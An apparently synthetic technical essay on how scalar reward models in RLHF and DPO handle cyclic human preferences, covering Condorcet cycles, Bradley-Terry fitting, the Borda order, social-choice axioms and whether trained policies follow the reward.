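# Scalar reward models and the transitivity of trained preferences

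## Background: from pairwise judgments to a trained model

In the preference training stage of building a language model, people compare pairs of its answers and an algorithm shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. Most versions convert the comparisons into a numerical score for each answer. These scores always rank the answers in a consistent order, even though a group's preferences sometimes have no such order.

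Suppose a user writes that a friend forgot their birthday and asks what to do. There are three candidate answers. A is one blunt sentence, B is a page of practical advice, and C is sympathetic and contains little else. The annotators, the people whose job is to compare the answers, fall into three groups of equal size:

| Annotators who mainly want | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
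| Plain speaking | A | B | C |
| Substance | B | C | A |
| Kindness | C | A | B |

If two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, no set of scores can match all three majorities. For example, if A scores above B and B scores above C, then A also scores above C, which two thirds of annotators disagree with. Giving all three the same score matches none of the majorities.

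One argument about this kind of training holds that the finished model will have non-circular preferences even where the human feedback was circular, because the scores used to train it cannot represent a circle. Testing that argument requires some terms from voting theory and the psychology of choice.

### Transitivity and the Condorcet cycle

Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C means also preferring A to C. Decision theorists generally accept transitivity as a principle of rationality, although people often violate it when they choose between pairs (Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker, 1995, *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*). In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem showing that a single numerical utility can represent someone's preferences if those preferences satisfy transitivity and a few other axioms. In *Lecture 8*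 of his 2026 course on preference training, Nathan Lambert describes this theorem as the usual justification for fitting one score per answer. He thinks the axioms mostly fail for real annotators, whose preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can become intransitive when the choice is complicated.

The circle in the birthday example arises without any of those failings. Each annotator ranks the answers consistently, and the circle appears only when the majority preference is counted for each pair. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in the eighteenth century. The group then has no Condorcet winner, meaning an answer that a majority prefers to every other answer.

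How often majorities cycle depends on who is voting. If a very large electorate picked rankings of three candidates at random, majorities would cycle about 8.8% of the time. In the larger collections of real ballots, under 1% of three-candidate elections with hundreds or thousands of voters contain a cycle. Cycles are more common in small groups. In a set of some 10,000 online polls, 17% of those with at least ten votes contained a cycle, compared with 1.2% of those with at least 300. Preference data with a handful of labels per comparison is closer to the small polls than to a general election.

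### Transitivity when choices vary

The definition above assumes that a chooser gives the same answer every time. But the psychologist Amos Tversky noted that people who face the same pair repeatedly often choose differently on different occasions, and he suggested defining preference in terms of probabilities (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, *Transitivity of preferences*, 2011). This probabilistic definition also covers a population, where the probability is the share of people who prefer A to B.

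Weak stochastic transitivity is the looser of the two usual conditions. It requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity starts from the same premises but requires A's win rate over C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two rates. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, weak transitivity requires A to beat C at least 50% of the time, and strong transitivity requires at least 70%.

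A chooser can satisfy weak transitivity often and strong transitivity noticeably less often. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tests JEV, a model that makes pairwise judgments, on replications of political science studies. Across 11,841 ordered triples, weak transitivity held in 98.37% and strong transitivity in 80.21%. JEV was more reliable about which of two items ranked higher than about how much higher it ranked.

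Choices can fail even the weak condition without anybody having circular preferences. The birthday annotators fail it, with a 67% majority at each step of the circle, although each annotator is consistent. The same could be true of one person whose ranking changes with mood. Regenwetter and his co-authors modelled people as mixtures of consistent rankings and found that data from many experiments designed to provoke intransitive choices fit transitive preferences.

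Such mixtures cannot explain every combination of preference rates. Any consistent ranking agrees with at least one and at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012) uses this to show that the rates for the three statements must add up to between 1 and 2. The birthday example reaches the upper limit, because each of its three rates is two thirds. If each step had 80% support, the total would be 2.4, which no mixture of consistent rankings could produce.

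### From comparisons to scores to a policy

The standard way to train on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good demonstrations. An annotator looks at a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Some projects collect finer judgments, such as the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, but Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces them to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Other projects ask annotators to rank several responses, then split each ranking into pairs. One annotator's ranking can't contain a cycle, so the pairs taken from it are consistent, and any cycle must come from combining different annotators' rankings.

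Next comes the reward model, usually a language model with its output replaced by a single number. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links scores to choices:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A response that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores two points higher has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of $\log(1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))})$ over all pairs, where $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one.

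The Bradley-Terry formula requires more of the reward model than the absence of cycles. With the earlier rates of 60% and 70%, it multiplies odds of 1.5 and 2.33 to get 3.5 to 1, so A must beat C about 78% of the time. This is more than strong transitivity requires, as is always the case when both starting rates exceed one half. Statisticians use the term "linear stochastic transitivity" for the general property that items can be given scores so that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between them. Singh and Davidov (2026), who develop tests for cyclic structure in comparison data, describe it as a central assumption that people rarely check and that real data commonly violate.

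In the last stage the algorithm trains the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy because it amounts to a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the usual objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term rewards responses with high scores. The second penalizes moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the model before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are. The best policy multiplies each response's probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so the total is one. Without the penalty, it would put all its probability on the top-scoring response.

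A smaller $\beta$ makes the policy more sensitive to differences in score. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a response that scores one point higher than another gains on it by a factor of about 7. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the factor is about 55. For this reason, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that an error in combining annotators' views can look minor in the scores but have a large effect on the policy.

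Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, under the same Bradley-Terry assumption. Each response still has a score, its implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy.

### Preferences, fitted models and elicited choices

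In this process, "the preferences" can refer to three separate things, each of which could be transitive or not.

The annotators' preferences are facts about people, specifically what share of the population would prefer each response in a pair to the other. Halpern and colleagues observe that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. The birthday circle would then be measurement error, whereas under the reading in the table above it accurately describes three groups who want different things.

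A reward model fitted to annotators' preferences scores responses one at a time, so its ranking is transitive even if their preferences are not. A preference model fitted to the same data takes two responses together and predicts which one people would choose. It doesn't have to score each response separately, and without such scores it can represent cyclic preferences. Nash learning from human feedback uses a preference model of this kind to train a policy.

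Finally, the trained model's elicited choices are what it picks when a prompt presents two options and asks it to choose. They differ from how likely the model is to write each option unprompted, and from the score that a reward model would assign. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) gives a typical procedure. The experimenters took sets of items, including jokes and the people in moral dilemmas, and forced a range of open-weight models to choose between the two items in every possible pair. They gave the items random identifiers and told the model to return the identifier of its choice. Some questions had right answers, such as which of two American cities has more people, while others, such as which joke is funnier, did not.

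Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model can combine people's views in a way that has a desirable property and still produce a policy that lacks it. Drawing conclusions about one of the three objects from evidence about the previous one therefore requires further argument.

### Counting cycles

The usual way to measure intransitivity is to look at items three at a time. Three items make three pairs, and each pair has two possible winners, so there are eight possible results, which Maas and colleagues go through. In six, one item wins twice, another wins once and the last never wins, which gives an ordinary ranking. In the other two, every item wins exactly once, forming a cycle in one direction or the other. A chooser who flips a fair coin for each pair therefore produces a cycle in one triple out of four on average.

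With more items nobody needs to inspect the triples individually. A triple without a cycle has exactly one item that beats both of the others. If item $i$ beats $s_i$ items in total, it plays that role in $\binom{s_i}{2}$ triples, and whatever remains after subtracting all of these must be cyclic:

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{s_i}{2}$$

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses this count to judge language models as rankers. It also uses a coefficient that the statisticians Kendall and Smith introduced, which is one minus the ratio of $T$ to its largest possible value. A coefficient of 1 means no cycles. JEV compared every pair in a set of 80 responses. Of the 82,160 triples in that set, 639 (0.8%) were cyclic, which gives a coefficient of 0.97.

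The triples in a large set can't all be cyclic at once, because they share pairs. At most 40% can be cyclic with seven items and about 28% with thirty, and the maximum falls towards 25% as the set grows. On a long list, a judge who flips a coin for each pair will therefore produce close to the maximum share of cyclic triples, and a rate of 20% is very high.

Some studies use a pass-fail test instead of counting intransitive triples. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) takes seven moral principles, which make 35 triples, and estimates how often a model chooses each principle over each other one. The model passes only if its majority choices are transitive in every triple. A stricter version also requires the model to choose the same principle in each pair at least 90% of the time. A model that passes only the looser test ranks the principles but doesn't follow that ranking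 consistently.

Noise affects both methods. A chooser that has a score for every option will still sometimes produce cycles if its choices vary randomly around those scores. With the 60%, 70% and 78% probabilities from the Bradley-Terry example, and one choice per pair, it produces a cycle 19% of the time. The birthday population's preferences really are circular, yet it produces a cycle only a third of the time if a different random annotator judges each pair. Rubinstein and Segal prove that no mixture of consistent rankings can produce cycles more often than that under this procedure. They conclude that seeing few cycles does not show that a chooser has transitive preferences and makes occasional mistakes.

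Repeating each comparison helps tell these cases apart. The table gives the chance of a cycle in one triple when a single independent choice decides each pair, and when a majority of five independent choices does.

| Chooser | One choice per pair | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry scores (60%, 70%, 78%) | 19% | 9% |
| Fair coin | 25% | 25% |
| Birthday population | 33% | 50% |

With more repetitions, the first row goes to zero and the last to 100%, while the coin's result does not change. Maas and colleagues use the same idea in a method they developed for an analysis of treatments for cancer of the larynx. The method corrects cycles that depend on unstable choices, but stops if it finds a cycle among choices that came out the same way every time, since that cycle may be genuine.

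Repeating a question to a language model is a limited check on its answer, because the model can reliably repeat a mistake. One source of such mistakes is the order of the options. When JEV gave its chosen option a probability between 0.50 and 0.70, swapping the two statements changed the winner in 11% of pairs. When the probability was above 0.95, swapping them changed the winner in none of the 12,103 pairs. Pokharel and colleagues explain that consistency across runs also differs from transitivity. A chooser that makes a new random ranking for every run is transitive within each run, but its answers can change between runs. A chooser that gives the same circular answers every time is consistent but not transitive.

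Their own data show how hard it is to infer structure from a cycle rate. They had three small open models prioritise homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. The share of cyclic triples stayed roughly flat as the number of items grew, whereas in their simulated Bradley-Terry chooser it fell towards zero. This difference doesn't show that something other than noisy scores produced the models' choices, because they added items differently in the two cases. In the simulation, every added item widened the range of scores, so most triples became easy to rank. For the models, they drew random subsets from a fixed list, and a random subset has on average the same share of cyclic triples as the whole list, whatever produced the choices.

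### Where training still uses scores

Developers still use scores fitted to human preferences, though for a narrower range of tasks than a few years ago. Lambert says they use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which poem is better or which tone is kinder. Open reward models still closely follow the 1952 Bradley-Terry formula. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models on 26 million preference pairs using only the Bradley-Terry objective, and the largest outperformed all existing open reward models on seven benchmarks. The leading companies publish little about this stage, so their methods are harder to establish.

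For mathematics and programming, developers now often use verifiable rewards, where a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs tests on the code. Liu and colleagues argue that such simple rules often can't capture complex human preferences. Rubrics are a more recent attempt to cover open-ended tasks. *C2* (2026) describes their adoption as a reward signal for these tasks, and uses ordinary preference pairs to train a model to write rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, treats rubrics as a complement to verifiable rewards and cites work in which a mixture of the two did better than either alone.

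All of these end in a single number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how a language model assesses a response against each criterion in a rubric and the training system then combines the results into a scalar reward. In the version that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies, the criteria carry positive or negative weights and the total lies between 0 and 1. A test of correctness produces no cycles, since right answers beat wrong ones, but a rubric's total can hide one. If plain speaking, substance and kindness were three criteria instead of three groups of annotators, and the birthday answers ranked the same way on each as before, A would still beat B, B would beat C and C would beat A on a majority of criteria, but the weighted total would put the answers in order or tie them.

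## Theory: what fitting a single score does to cyclic feedback

A weighted total can hide a cycle, but no set of scores can reproduce one. Suppose some scores did, so that in every pair the response most people prefer has the higher score:

1. Majorities prefer A to B and B to C, so $r(A) > r(B)$ and $r(B) > r(C)$.
2. It follows that $r(A) > r(C)$.
3. A majority also prefers C to A, so $r(C) > r(A)$, which contradicts line 2.

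The argument applies to any method that gives each response one number and predicts that the response with the higher number wins. It does not depend on the Bradley-Terry formula, the size of the reward model or the amount of data.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a version of the proof that also measures how badly a set of preferences fits. Around any loop of responses, the score differences cancel:

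$$[r(A)-r(B)] + [r(B)-r(C)] + [r(C)-r(A)] = 0$$

Under Bradley-Terry, each difference equals the log odds of the corresponding preference, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the share who prefer the first response to the share who prefer the second. The three log odds must therefore add up to zero. In the birthday example, each is log 2, so they add up to about 2.1. Dong and her co-authors use the square of this total to derive a lower bound on the extra loss of any reward model.

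The formula also forces strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then $r(A)-r(B)$ and $r(B)-r(C)$ are both zero or more. Their sum, $r(A)-r(C)$, is therefore at least as large as either one. Since the win rate rises with the difference in scores, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

### Transitive preferences that do not fit

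Preferences without a cycle can still fail to fit a single score. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) show this in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* for the Elo rating used in chess, which has the same formula as Bradley-Terry. In their family of three-player games, one player narrowly beats both of the others. Suppose A beats each of B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. The majorities give the order A, B, C, and A is the Condorcet winner. But the fitted scores put B above A, because B's large margin over C outweighs A's two small ones. With A's win rates at 55%, this happens whenever B beats C more than 65% of the time.

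These preferences satisfy weak transitivity but not strong transitivity, which would require A to beat C at least 90% of the time. Even strong transitivity doesn't guarantee an exact Bradley-Terry fit. In the earlier example with rates of 60% and 70%, strong transitivity allows a third rate of 70%, but Bradley-Terry requires 78%.

A poor Bradley-Terry fit is therefore weak evidence of cycles. For example, JEV's judgments broke the strong condition far more often than the weak one.

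### Why DPO has the same limit

DPO has no separate reward model, so it might seem to escape the proof. Its derivation shows why it does not. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the objective that RLHF already uses. For a single prompt $x$, it is to choose the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

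Take the reweighted reference policy described earlier, with its normalising term written as $Z(x)$:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

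The next step is to solve for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical for a language model. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. What remains for each response is its implicit reward, and putting the implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

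$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Rafailov et al. also prove that, under mild conditions, every reward function has a policy whose implicit rewards differ from it only by a constant that depends on the prompt. DPO can therefore express every preference pattern that a Bradley-Terry reward model can, and no others. The implicit reward is still one number per response, so the three-line proof still applies.

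In DPO, each comparison raises the log probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is larger the more the implicit rewards favor the rejected response. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so all implicit rewards are zero and every comparison produces an equally large update. If the data contain one comparison for each step of a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, each response is chosen once and rejected once, and its two updates cancel. If the policy could adjust each response's probability separately, the three would keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy.

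Several later methods have the same restriction. According to Raheja and Pochhi's survey, DPO, identity preference optimization (IPO) and SLiC-HF all use a loss that depends on the same difference in implicit rewards. IPO, for example, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, which changes how strongly a comparison affects training, but each response still has a single implicit reward.

### What the fit recovers

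If no scores can match the preferences, training still produces some scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove which ones. For a given pair, let $p$ be the share of annotators who prefer the first response and $q$ the share that the scores predict. The average loss on that pair is the entropy of $p$, which no choice of scores can change, plus the KL divergence from $p$ to $q$. Training on all the data therefore minimises

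$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{\text{pair}}\;\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{pair}}\,\|\,q_{\text{pair}})$$

where the weight $w_{\text{pair}}$ is the fraction of comparisons that involve that pair. The result is the closest Bradley-Terry distribution to the real preferences, with closeness weighted by how often annotators compared each pair. A pair that nobody compared has no weight at all.

More data brings the fit closer to this target, but not to preferences outside the Bradley-Terry family. Pukdee and co-authors tested this on synthetic preferences that violated the formula but had a known closest match. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores' error relative to that match fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in predicted preference rates fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall from 6.9 to 2.8 for synthetic preferences that obeyed the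 formula.

They also show that a dataset can satisfy Bradley-Terry because of how developers built it. If the chosen response comes from one source and the rejected response independently from another, the resulting preferences always fit Bradley-Terry, and each response's score is the log ratio of its probabilities under the two sources. Data synthesised from a "good" generator and a "bad" one would therefore contain no population-level cycles, even if people's preferences among the same responses were cyclic. Making the chosen response by editing the rejected one breaks the independence, which they treat as a sign that the formula may be wrong for the data.

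### The fitted scores follow the Borda order

When annotators compare all pairs equally often and the scores can take any values, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda score, which is a response's average win rate against all the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. The name comes from an eighteenth-century election method in which a candidate earns points for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

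Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, raising or lowering a response's score slightly makes no difference, so the derivative is zero. Working out that derivative shows that the response's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \text{average over } z \text{ of } \sigma(r(y)-r(z))$$

The right-hand side increases with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda score also has a higher fitted score. They trace the identity to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929, before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.

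The identity explains the misordering in the chess example, where A wins 55% of its comparisons on average and B wins 67.5%. Misordering cannot happen under strong transitivity. If A beats B, then A does at least as well as B against every third response, so A has the higher Borda score and the fit orders them correctly, although its predicted percentages may still be wrong.

Siththaranjan et al. assume unlimited data and add a small penalty on large scores to guarantee a finite solution. Their theorem covers hidden context, their term for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion in use. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for example, some comparisons concern helpfulness and others harmlessness. Siththaranjan et al. also point out that annotators could gain by misreporting their preferences, because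 voters in Borda elections can.

### A worked example

Suppose annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. The rates add up to 1.9, so people who each have a consistent ranking could produce them. But the log odds around the loop add up to about 1.66 instead of zero, so no scores fit all three rates.

If each pair is compared equally often, the Borda scores are 0.55 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.45 for B. If we set C's fitted score to zero, the matching condition gives A a score of $g$ and B a score of $-g$, where $\sigma(2g)+\sigma(g) = 1.1$, so $g \approx 0.13$. The table compares the real rates with these fitted rates and with the rates fitted when A and B are never compared.

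| Preference | Real rate | Fit with equal comparisons | Fit without A–B comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 57% | 31% |
| B over C | 60% | 47% | 60% |
| C over A | 60% | 47% | 60% |
| Resulting order | none | A, C, B | B, C, A |

The fitted order A, C, B contradicts two of the three majorities, while A, B, C would contradict only one, so the fit doesn't minimise the number of majorities it overrules. It puts the widest gap between A and B, where the majority is largest, and places C between them.

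The fit is barely better than guessing by the usual measure, average loss. Its loss is 0.689, compared with 0.693 for a model that gives every pair even odds and 0.652 for a preference model that predicts each rate exactly. Such small differences in score can still change the policy a lot. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the probability of A rises by a factor of about 15 relative to B and nearly 4 relative to C, although 60% of annotators prefer C to A.

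Without A–B comparisons, the remaining two rates no longer form a loop, so the scores match them perfectly. The reward model adds the two score differences to predict the missing pair, and gets 69% of people preferring B to A, when 70% actually prefer A to B. The error can't be detected from the training data. Leaving out a different pair changes the ranking to A, B, C if nobody compares C with A, or to C, A, B if nobody compares B with C.

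As A–B comparisons become rarer relative to the other two pairs, the gaps between the three scores shrink. The scores are equal when A–B comparisons are half as common, and the order reverses when they are rarer still.

Duplicate responses can have the same effect. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models often generate many rewordings of one answer, and that the Borda rule is sensitive to such near-copies. Suppose the dataset contains two versions of C that people like equally, and annotators compare every pair equally often. Every response then has a Borda score of exactly 0.50. Adding a third such version of C puts B first and A last, even though nobody's opinion of A, B or C has changed.

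Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model depends on the policy that generated the responses, since each score implicitly compares a response with the rest of the training data. When preferences are cyclic, this can make the top-scoring response keep changing as training is repeated. Suppose the developer collects new comparisons by sampling pairs from a policy that writes one of three responses 60% of the time and each of the other two 20% of the time. If the policy favours A, C gets the highest new score; if it favours C, B does; and if it favours B, A does. In principle, a preference model does not depend on the policy in this way, because it learns each pair's preference rate separately.

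In a perfectly symmetric cycle, such as the birthday example, every response has a Borda score of one half, so the fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts that people are evenly split on every pair. The result would be the same if each majority were 51% or 99%, or if annotators had no preference.

This kind of symmetry is also fragile. Munos and his co-authors describe three types of people whose combined preferences form a symmetric cycle when the types are equally common. If one type becomes slightly rarer than the others, one response scores highest, and if that type becomes slightly more common, a different response scores highest. A policy that maximises reward without a KL penalty switches completely from one response to the other, whereas the Nash solution changes smoothly. With a penalty, the reward-trained policy would also change gradually, because its probabilities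 depend continuously on the scores.

### Majorities and unanimity

Whether the Borda order is a bad outcome depends on what counts as a fair way to combine preferences. When there is a cycle, every ranking overrules some majority. The stronger criticism is that the fit can miss a ranking that respects every majority, even when there is no cycle and such a ranking exists.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue is the first choice of a majority and the Condorcet winner. But red wins seven of its ten individual comparisons and blue only six, so the Borda order puts red first. The fitted scores predict that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but 60% prefer blue.

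Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for breadth of acceptability. In the example, two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last. Someone who wants a model to avoid answers that a large minority dislikes might welcome the result. Halpern and colleagues also give the usual complaint that bland responses can beat distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition.

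Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, raise a more serious objection based on two requirements from voting theory. Pairwise majority consistency requires the method to produce any ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair. Pareto optimality requires the method to rank one response above another when everyone prefers the first. Bradley-Terry with unrestricted scores satisfies the second requirement but not the first. Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry can fail both when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of each response. This holds even with complete rankings from every annotator, equal numbers of comparisons, and annotators whose own preferences are weighted sums of the same features. Other common loss functions fail too.

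It seems strange that a method could reject a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain it with a single annotator and a reward model whose feature weights have a fixed total size. Their example works with three responses whose two features are as follows:

| Response | First feature | Second feature | Annotator's score |
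|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Z | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The annotator gives the features weights of 0.5 and 1, and so prefers X to Z and Z to Y. Putting more weight on the first feature greatly improves the fit to both comparisons involving X. Z and Y differ so little that no allowed weights change the loss on their comparison by much. The best fit therefore puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, which places Y above Z. In real training the weights need not have a fixed size, but disagreement between groups similarly limits how large they can grow, because a large gap in either direction on a disputed pair raises the loss.

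A more flexible reward model does not remove the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both requirements can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and that Pareto optimality can fail for small neural networks of any fixed width if their parameters are bounded. They fix the size of the model first and then construct data on which it fails. For polynomials of degree $d$, the construction uses $d(d+1)+2$ responses, which is 8 for degree two and 112 for degree ten. The theorems therefore don't show that a large reward model fails on ordinary data.

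Changing the data can restore Pareto optimality for weighted-sum rewards in an idealised setting where the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Even then, the reward can contradict majority preferences that are consistent with one another.

A reward model's flexibility also affects whether it can distinguish the responses in a cycle. If its internal representation treats two responses as identical, it must give them the same score, and any cycle that depends on the difference between them is lost. Dong and colleagues divide the extra loss into a part due to treating different responses as identical and a part due to preferences that no score can fit. In experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot conversations, a more detailed representation reduced the first part and increased the second. They report that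 the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Where each representation keeps all the distinctions of the one before, a rise in the total must come from imperfect fitting and not from cycles alone, because the more detailed model could always reuse the earlier scores.

### When reward training respects majorities

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if it fails such basic requirements. They answer that the data usually contain only one label per comparison, because labels are expensive. They assume that every possible pair of responses has exactly one label, and they allow the labels to form cycles. Under these assumptions they prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model satisfies pairwise majority consistency and gives the top score to a Condorcet winner if there is one.

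This is because each observed rate is now either 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score depends only on how many others it beat. A response that beat all the others must have the highest score. If the labels form a cycle of three, each response has one win and the scores are equal.

The theorem is correct, but it uses "majority" in an unusual sense. When each pair has a single label, the majority is whatever that one annotator said, so the theorem guarantees agreement with the recorded labels, which may differ from what most people prefer. In the colour example, suppose a different randomly chosen person judges each pair. Red then beats both other colours 40% of the time, blue does so 36% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time. Red is more likely to come out on top than blue, even though most people rank blue first. A reward model that learns from many similar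 prompts would in effect average over such draws, which brings back the Borda order.

The requirement that someone judges every pair also matters, as the missing A–B comparison showed. Xiao and his co-authors note that some public datasets have only two responses per prompt, so no cycle can form within a prompt. They cite OpenAI's InstructGPT as a more realistic case, in which labellers received four to nine responses to rank. If one labeller ranks them all, the reward model only has to reproduce that person's ranking.

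The paper calls RLHF's consistency with majorities "largely incidental", since it results from the cost of labels. For data with several labels per pair, the paper proposes taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. The fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority. With complete rankings from all annotators and unrestricted scores, this satisfies both requirements that Ge and her co-authors tested. In the colour example it puts blue first. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems already reduce labels to majority votes.

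This remedy also depends on unrestricted scores. Ge and her co-authors prove that when scores are weighted sums of features, using majority votes restores consistency with majorities, but any method that uses only the majority result for each pair can still overrule a unanimous preference. They also construct a rule that satisfies both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top. Each position goes to the response with the most majority wins among those that some set of weights could place there without violating unanimity. They present the rule as a theoretical benchmark and do not try to outperform existing training methods.

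Majority voting does not let a single score represent a cycle either. If A beats B 70% of the time and the other two majorities in the cycle are 60%, each response beats exactly one other, so the Copeland rule gives all three the same score. The larger majority for A over B, which determined the order under the standard fit, has no effect.

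## Theory: whether a scalar reward makes the model's own choices transitive

The results so far concern scores fitted to people's preferences. The argument that training installs transitivity goes further, to the choices a finished model makes when someone asks it to choose. Written out, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A scalar reward puts responses in a transitive order.
2. Training makes the policy follow the reward.
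3. So the trained model's preferences are transitive.

Premise 1 is generally accepted. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) objects that scalar rewards impose "a total ordering on preferences", and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) extends the objection to reward models that combine several scores into one. Both objections concern how a score represents human preferences, not whether it determines the model's own. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), who measured the preferences of 23 language models in *Utility Engineering*, deny that it does and warn that reward models "should not be conflated with an LLM's own internal values".

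### Does the policy follow the reward?

Premise 2 is only roughly true, even in theory. The best policy under the usual objective reweights the reference policy, so a response that was unlikely before training can stay unlikely despite a high score. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, work out the size of this effect. If preferences obey Bradley-Terry and a share $\alpha$ of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, perfect training gives

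$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose 60% of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of $y_1$ over $y_2$ by about 58. If the reference policy made $y_2$ 1,000 times as likely as $y_1$, $y_2$ is still about 17 times as likely after training.

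Chen and her co-authors found that four open chat models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 40% to 42% of pairs, or 53% to 54% after adjusting for length. Perfect training would typically have reached 93% to 99% without the adjustment. These models are small and long out of date, but the formula applies to any policy trained on this objective.

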